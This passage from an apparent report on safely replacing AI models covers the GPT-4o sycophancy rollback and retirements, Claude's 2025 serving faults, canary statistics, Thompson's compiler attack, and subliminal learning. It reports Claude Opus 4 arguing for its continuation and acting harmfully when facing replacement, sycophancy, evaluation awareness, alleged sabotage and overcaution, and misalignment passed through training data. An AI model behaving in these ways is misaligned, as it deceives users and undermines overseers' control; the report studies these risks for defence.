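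With an AI-built successor, the rule must also cover the material that the incumbent produces. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as input from users. Training examples, tool descriptions and test cases written by an incumbent should be checked just as strictly, because they come from inside the company in large numbers, and often nobody makes a separate decision to release them. As CrowdStrike's validator showed, checking such material only against its specification can miss a mistake in the specification itself. It would be safer to train a small model on a sample of the new data and see how it behaves.

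Withdrawing a faulty change to a model is also quicker than repairing its effects. A company can restore an old system prompt in seconds, but that does not undo the notes, file edits and emails an agent produced under the faulty one. To find those, the company needs the version number logged with each action. It also needs a way to make repairs without going through the faulty agent, which might be as hard to reach as a computer that crashes before it can download the fix.

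## GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026, one update withdrawn and one retirement reversed

The faults at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were obvious, but a language model can fail in a way that its users enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August the company replaced GPT-4o, then brought it back because so many users objected.

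### The April update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

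The fault came from training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first, shorter account, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

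The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts before release, generally looked good. The A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, also looked good. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It launched the update because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

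### Why approval scores missed it

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new reward signal used the same clicks, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had just trained the model to do.

Suppose users ask whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. A candid answer that lists the risks gets a thumbs-up from 55 users in 100, and an answer that praises their courage gets one from 70. Training on these ratings pushes the model towards praise, and the A/B test shows a 15-point improvement. Running the test on ten times as many users would only make the company more certain of that figure. Some users may regret the advice a year later, when their savings have run out, but the test ends too early to measure that.

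To catch sycophancy, someone other than the flattered user has to decide what a good answer is. A tester can ask each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the model changes its answer to match. OpenAI already had a standard for such tests in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy.

AI graders can cause the same problem without any users, because a successor trained on an incumbent's grades learns to produce whatever the incumbent scores highly, such as long, confident answers. A company therefore needs at least some graders that played no part in training.

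The testers' complaint was vague, and a company that cancelled every release over a vague complaint would release very little. It would have been more practical for OpenAI to delay the update for a few days, ask the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, and turn those into a test.

### What OpenAI changed

Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. After the rollback, it said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had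 not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

A later incident suggests that live monitoring can work when it measures something other than approval. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. Those flags did not depend on whether users liked the answers, though the monitoring still caught the problem only after the model had reached users.

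### The retirement that lasted a day

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period. Their old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model.

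OpenAI had a reasonable motive for replacing ChatGPT's menu of models. The menu confused people, and many stayed with the default and never tried a better model. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. But one user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that some people had used their favourite models as therapists and friends. Experienced users also disliked not knowing which model would answer.

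The router then failed for part of the first day. In a post that Willison reproduced, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who had already lost the old models could not switch back to them in the app while OpenAI repaired the router.

On 8 August Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called suddenly removing models that people depended on in their work a mistake. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that not offering GPT-4o at least in the interim "was a miss". OpenAI could probably restore the model so quickly only because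 it was still running it for API customers.

The protests do not prove that GPT-4o was the better model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that it had a reputation for pleasing people even without the April update. Days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some users may have missed the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to reduce. Still, people who depend on a model can be hurt when it disappears overnight, even if they would have been better off never depending on it. A transition period would have helped them without committing OpenAI to keep the model.

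### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since gained a better personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If the base was anything like the 700 million who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025, 0.1% is several hundred thousand people.

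Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task) until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations and Custom GPTs then moved to newer models. The API did not change. This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

Fifteen days was short for "plenty of notice". In May 2026, OpenAI announced longer periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. The February retirement was still much safer than the one in August 2025, because by February GPT-5.2 and its predecessors had been in use for months. In August, OpenAI would have needed GPT-4o if its newest model had failed, but by February it had other models to fall back on. A company can use a usage figure such as 0.1% to estimate how many people will miss a model, but it also has to consider whether it still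 needs the model as a fallback.

### Counting the cases that break

A successor can be better on average and worse for a particular user. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a measure of this for image recognition, the negative flip rate. It is the share of all cases that the incumbent got right and the successor gets wrong. Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 4% of the cases break:

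| | Successor right | Successor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Incumbent wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The successor repaired 70 cases and broke 40, which gives the net gain of 30, or 3 percentage points. The two accuracy figures alone do not show that 40 cases broke, because they would be the same if the successor had repaired 30 and broken none, or repaired 100 and broken 70.

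The broken cases are 4% of all cases, 4.4% of those the incumbent got right, and 57% of the successor's errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls the last figure the negative flip impact. Readers need to check which figure a study reports. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* reports the second. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5 on a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but 365 answers went from right to wrong. The study reports these as 29.3% of the 1,245 questions Qwen2.5 had got right. They are 12.2% of all the questions.

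Even 4% can matter a great deal to one person. If someone relies on 20 tasks that the incumbent handles correctly, and each independently has a 4.4% chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is about 60%.

Some flips occur even without any deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% in either direction. In another experiment, they trained the new network with a penalty for departing from the old one's outputs, and a larger penalty on images the old one had got right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and barely changed the error rate. With a language model, the same method might also copy unwanted behaviours from the old model.

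Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. They counted a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems became reliably worse. The average rose in six of their nine comparisons, which covered three kinds of question and three upgrades, but in each of those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. A release test based only on averages would have passed the new model in all six cases. Ordinary workloads may show lower rates, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still gave mixed results.

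They also checked what a company would have seen if it had asked each question once. In the nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable losses. The single answers missed another 115 reliable losses. A company that can't run every question 50 times could run the whole test a few times, then do more runs only on the questions that appear to have changed or that matter most.

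On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the answer had to meet the requirements exactly. Under looser scoring, which ignores small differences in format, the gap was 0.04 points. Most people would hardly notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found comparable problems between versions of Claude in a small manual trial. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

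Counting flips would not have caught the April update if OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks to decide which answers were right, because flattery would have counted as an improvement. The count also gives every case the same weight, so a company should separately list the cases the new model must never get wrong, such as those where it should tell the user to call an ambulance.

### What a rollback has to restore

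To reproduce a system's past behaviour, according to Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a team has to fix its code, data, weights, prompts and execution environment at their old versions. For a language model in use, the list looks like this:

| Part | What to keep | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file that was in use | The company has no incumbent to return to |
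| Serving software | The program that runs the model, its settings and the API version | The same weights give different answers, or requests fail |
| Prompts | The old system prompt and customers' own old prompts | The incumbent gets instructions written for the successor |
| Tools | The versions and descriptions that the incumbent used | A valid request does something unintended |
| Stored memory | A copy from before the switch and a log of later entries | The successor's notes keep influencing the incumbent |
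| User adaptations | Custom GPTs, personal instructions, fine-tuned versions and programs that read the output | Users have the old model back, but their own work no longer fits it |

A model's settings can matter as much as its weights. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two levels and accidentally shortened it at a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, after more than three weeks. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause. A single failure could also be chance, and nobody outside the company can tell which it was without a record of the serving software.

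The interface around the model may also have changed. Anthropic removed three settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A program written for an older model may still set the temperature, and that request fails under the new version. Returning to the old model may therefore require returning to the old API version.

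Customers' prompts present a similar problem. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio tests its prompts on each new model and rewrites the ones that fail. The first migration took a couple of months, and a more structured method later cut this to about two weeks. A customer that has rewritten its prompts can return to the old model quickly only if the old prompts still exist. Otherwise, the old model may fit the new prompts as badly as Knight Capital's old code fit the new orders.

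Memory is the hardest part to restore, because some of the entries saved since the switch are worth keeping. Suppose a user told ChatGPT about a nut allergy on 26 April 2025, and on the same day the sycophantic model saved a note that the user's business plan was brilliant. Restoring a copy from 23 April would delete both. Keeping everything would let the praise influence the older model, and OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. If each entry records which model version wrote it, the company can review the entries from those days and keep the facts that came from the user.

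### Stored weights and a standby model

Anthropic has made a public promise about the first item on the list. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this but pointed to the risk if the company ceases to exist, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights then.

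In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to object. A model with that tendency would be a poor choice to build its own successor. Anthropic hopes that preserving the weights of retired models will make such behaviour less likely, though it also relies on training. Its other reasons for preserving them include research on old models, users who value them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also interviews a model before retirement and keeps the answers with the weights, but a complete record of how to run the model would be more useful for a later rollback.

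*Model deprecations* commits Anthropic to giving at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired from Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026. If a customer there now finds that the replacement makes serious mistakes, they can't switch back, even though Anthropic still has the old model's weights.

A standby model can take traffic at once because it is already running on servers with enough spare capacity, with its prompts, tools and current safety filters in place. Keeping one ready is expensive. Anthropic says it retires models because it estimates that the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, remained available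 to paying users of claude.ai and by request through the API. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models. Opus 3 would also be a poor fallback for a company's main service, since it dates from March 2024 and is far less capable than its successors.

In the April rollback, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore a version that had served nearly all of ChatGPT's users four days earlier, partly because it moved slowly to keep the service stable. Restoring a model from storage after a year would probably take longer.

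A company could reduce the cost by keeping the old model running on a small share of traffic, such as 2%, after the switch. This would keep its software in working order and let the company continue comparing the two models. In an emergency, the company would need servers for the other 98%, but it could take them from the successor as users move back. A standby for internal research would cost even less because it would serve only the company's own staff and agents. If the company had to pause an internal model, as OpenAI did in 2026, it could continue essential work on the older one.

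## Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and how much a canary release can detect

In August and early September 2025, three unrelated faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. The faults were in the software and settings that Anthropic used to run its models, not in the models' weights. Their overlap made each one harder to find, whereas OpenAI had one recent update to suspect when GPT-4o turned sycophantic in April 2025.

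### Three overlapping faults

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of Claude's degraded answers in 2025. The company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The routing error began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming feature that would let Claude Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least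 one misrouted message.

The output corruption began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. A model picks each token according to probabilities, and the wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should rarely have appeared there. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

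The most obscure fault came from the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. Before picking a token, the server finds the most likely candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method that should have been inaccurate only about unlikely ones. A compiler bug affected this method on Google's chips, but a December 2024 workaround for a related problem had been hiding it. On 26 August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem's cause, and the method began to return completely wrong candidates for some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

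Anthropic reversed the wrong setting on 2 September and began fixing the routing on 4 September. It rolled back the compiler change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. That was sensible, because reversing a small software change has little downside even if the suspicion is wrong.

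### Why it took weeks

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small canary groups first, but these checks missed the degradation users reported. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a corrupted step. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. The reports contradicted each other because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), still listed only two faults.

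Outright errors are much easier to notice than degraded answers. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. Anthropic was investigating by 17:29, according to its incident log, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that handle real requests. It added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and promised better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. His criticism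 is fair for the compiler fault, because an engineer can compare the approximate method with the exact one without prompting Claude, although the test would have to cover many batch sizes to find this bug.

### More complaints in 2026

The remedies of 2025 mostly concerned the servers, and the next faults were in the product built on top of them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

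- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays, but users preferred better answers, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
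- On 16 April it added length limits to the system prompt, including a maximum of 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

The bug in idle sessions got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. It would therefore be worth having each successor re-examine the code its predecessor recently wrote or approved.

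Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also plans a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a wait for problems to appear before the release goes further.

In November 2026 some users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) said the company does not degrade such answers when serving the model, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. According to *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026), the company attributed some of the reports to overcaution and said it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June. Users cannot tell a deliberate limit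 from an overcautious model or a server fault, so their complaints can reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

AI may not be much help with this yet. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says Claude is excellent at reading logs but still prone to confuse correlation with cause. That mistake is easy to make when several changes overlap.

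### How many cases a canary needs

Suppose a canary release produces no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need 3 million cases without a failure.

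Usually the incumbent fails sometimes too, and the company wants to know whether the successor fails more often. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offers a crude but memorable formula for the number of cases each version needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, p is 0.011 and d is 0.002. The result is 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.000004, or about 43,500 cases per version.

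With that many cases, the incumbent fails about 435 times and the successor about 522 times, a gap of 87. Two equally good versions would also differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31 failures. To limit false alarms to 5% of such comparisons, the company has to ignore gaps smaller than about 60, which is 1.96 standard deviations. If the successor's true failure rate is 1.2%, the gap will exceed 60 in about 80% of canary releases, so the test has 80% power. Skeptric's *Statistical Testing* explains that this power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both versions vary, gives 15.7, which rounds to the 16.

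| Failure rate rises from 1.0% to | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | about 290 |
| 2.0% | about 2,400 |
| 1.2% | about 43,500 |
| 1.1% | about 166,000 |

A small canary is therefore good at finding large faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends watching, usually for a few hours to a day, for problems such as a fivefold rise in crashes.

The number of answers needed to detect the routing error depends on which groups are compared. Anthropic did not publish how often misrouted requests got a bad answer, so suppose it was 25% of the time, against 5% for other requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 5% to 5.16%, which takes about 300,000 graded answers per version to detect. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 8.2%, and about 960 per version are enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly takes only about 50 answers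 from each, even when the misrouted share is tiny. Google's *Canarying Releases* likewise advises breaking measurements down by version, because a fault in a small group barely shows in the total. For a model, it makes sense to break them down by chip, server type and kind of task as well.

The company should also fix the number of cases in advance. Miller warns in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Retrying a failed canary makes it more likely that a bad release will pass. At 80% power, a worse successor passes a single canary 20% of the time, but if the company runs the canary up to three times and accepts any pass, the successor passes 49% of the time. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe a related risk in *Canary Analysis Service*. Google's automated system learns what is normal from past releases,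 so it eventually stops flagging a bad release that people keep retrying. An AI agent in charge of releases could retry far more often than a person would.

### Where the formulas break down

Both formulas work only if graders recognise every failure. If they catch only one in five, 3,000 cases with no recorded failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5% instead of 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same problem in medicine, where a report of no side effects means little unless researchers looked for them thoroughly. Long agent tasks are especially hard to grade. An agent may work for six hours, pass every test and leave a security hole, and the company will count the task as a success. Sending more traffic doesn't help if graders keep missing such faults. The company can estimate how much its graders miss by planting known faults in some of the work.

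The cases also have to be independent. For example, 3,000 clean messages might come from 150 sessions of 20 messages each. If a fault affects whole sessions, as tends to happen with sticky routing, there are only 150 cases, and the upper bound on the fault rate is 2% of sessions. Likewise, hundreds of steps in one agent task may amount to a single case. Agents can also affect each other. If the successor puts a bug in a shared code library, the incumbent's tasks may start to fail too, so the successor looks no worse by comparison. Separate copies of the code would prevent this during the canary, but the work would have to be merged later.

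Canary results can also differ from later behaviour because the canary ends too soon. In a four-hour canary, only tasks that take less than four hours finish, and these are probably the easier ones. Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. The Claude Code bug occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a 30-minute canary could not have triggered it at any volume of traffic.

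Some harm takes much longer to appear. Faulty training data, for instance, may show its effects only after the next model has learned from it. A company that observes 43,500 users for a day learns very little about their third month with the model. If the successor helps build models, the company can use the lineage record to keep code and data from the canary out of the next full training run until people have checked them.

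Evaluation awareness, which researchers have measured in recent models, can also distort canary results. A canary has an advantage over a benchmark because its requests are real, but the model may still detect a special system prompt, unusual monitoring or reduced permissions. If it behaves well only under those conditions, a million clean cases don't show how it will behave without them. And if the canary withholds a permission, such as access to the training cluster, the company has no evidence of how the model uses it. The prompt and tools should therefore match the full release as closely as safety allows, and the company should restart its count of clean cases when it grants a new permission.

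Conditions can change after a canary release even if the model stays the same. The load-balancing change of 29 August raised the share of misrouted requests twentyfold, and a canary of Sonnet 4 before that date could not have shown this increase. This is a good argument for the continuous evaluations that Anthropic introduced.

### How long the canary stage should last

The stage has to last long enough to collect the cases, finish the longest tasks and notice failures. A chat service can usually collect cases quickly. If it handles 2 million requests a day, a 1% canary collects 43,500 cases in just over two days. But if the company can grade only 3,000 answers a day from each version, grading that many takes about two weeks. A full week is a sensible minimum even when grading is faster, because people use a chat service differently at weekends and some faults appear only under heavy load.

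A coding agent needs a longer canary stage. Suppose the successor completes 1,000 independent tasks a day and the company wants to detect a rise in serious faults from 1% to 2%. That requires about 2,400 tasks, which take about two and a half days. If the longest task takes a day and most faulty code is found within ten days, the stage lasts about two weeks. For most of that time, the company can keep the successor on a small share of the work while tracking what happens to the code already written.

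Adding traffic soon brings little benefit, because the company needs about four times as many cases to detect a rise half as large. It is worthwhile if small differences matter and the grading is reliable, but it reveals almost nothing about faults that the graders cannot recognise or that have no chance to occur during the canary. Close reading is a better way to find faults that graders miss. If experts examine 200 randomly chosen agent tasks in detail and find no serious fault, the upper bound on the rate of serious faults is 1.5%. This bound is loose, but it covers security holes that an automatic grader would have counted as successes.

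## What a builder can pass on unseen, from compilers to language models

A canary release shows how a successor behaves, but not where its faults came from. Some faults come from the builder and don't appear in the material people review. Programmers first met this problem in compilers, which turn readable source code into a binary, the file of instructions the computer runs. People usually write a compiler in the same language it translates, so each version builds the next.

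### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a harmless example of the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). In the C language, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add this to a compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source once and builds a new binary. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the binary that compiles it already has the number. Every later compiler still has the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

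A flaw can survive in the same way. Thompson changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He built this compiler once and then restored the original source. The source was now clean, but the compiler binary still put both changes into every new compiler it built.

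According to Bruce Schneier's blog post *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim of Thompson's demonstration inspected the binary and still noticed nothing, because the compiler had also altered the inspection tool. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they cannot trust.

Passing on the vertical tab didn't require the skill or intent that his attack did. AI companies have begun to assess whether a model could corrupt its successors on purpose, but a successor can also inherit something that nobody meant to pass on.

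### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that there is a defence, after about twenty years in which many security experts thought there was none. Suppose a company has a compiler binary A, its source S and an unrelated compiler T, and that an earlier copy of A built A from S.

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, has different bytes from A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if T is honest, X does what S describes.
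2. Compile S again, this time with X. Because X follows the rules in S for choosing instructions, the result, Y, has exactly the bytes that an honest A would have.
3. Compare Y with A bit for bit. If they are identical, A matches its source. If A contains Thompson's changes, the two will differ.

Wheeler tried this on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate corruption.

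The method depends on several assumptions. The compiler must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives identical output, bit for bit. A compiler that writes the date into its output would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it. S must be the real source of A, and T must compile it correctly. T may have faults of its own, but it must not make the same hidden changes as A when it compiles S. The computer and the program that compares the files must also be free of tampering.

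A match also proves only that A corresponds to S. If S contains a flaw, both routes reproduce it, and people still have to find it by reading S.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Language models can inherit tendencies through text that shows no sign of them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in July 2025 and published a version in Nature in 2026. In their experiments, a teacher model writes training data and a student model learns from it.

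In the main experiment, the researchers gave the teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything other than numbers, such as 654, 823 and 571, in the requested format. They then fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, by briefly training it further on the remaining lists. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

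The same team then used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and control students trained on numbers from harmless teachers stayed under 1%. One student's marriage advice, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, became the headline of a news report (Hughes, 2026).

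To look for the trait in the data, Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the lists, and also put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method identified the trait (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). Shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect, so their order mattered as well as which ones appeared. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, which is much closer to the data that companies use.

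Transfer largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, the model from which later training starts. Training a Qwen student on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not give it the teacher's preference for owls, but such numbers did transfer a preference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. In a handover, it therefore matters whether the company built the successor on the incumbent's base. If it did, and the incumbent wrote the new training data, the conditions are close to those of the experiment.

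### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, it cannot move away from that goal and will normally move closer. This is true for any inputs, including ones unrelated to the goal.

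The proof is short. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. As Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, one gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

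δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change did not affect the outputs that the student copied. Since Δ reduced the teacher's error on its goal, a small step with a positive overlap also reduces the student's error on that goal.

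For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and training raised the teacher's by 0.3 and 0.1. On some unrelated input, the output is the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. With η = 0.5, the student raises its first weight by 0.1 and lowers its second by 0.1, which makes the outputs equal. Although the student's second weight moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's, the overlap between their weight changes is still positive, at 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The student has moved a fifth of the way along the teacher's step without any example of what the teacher learned.

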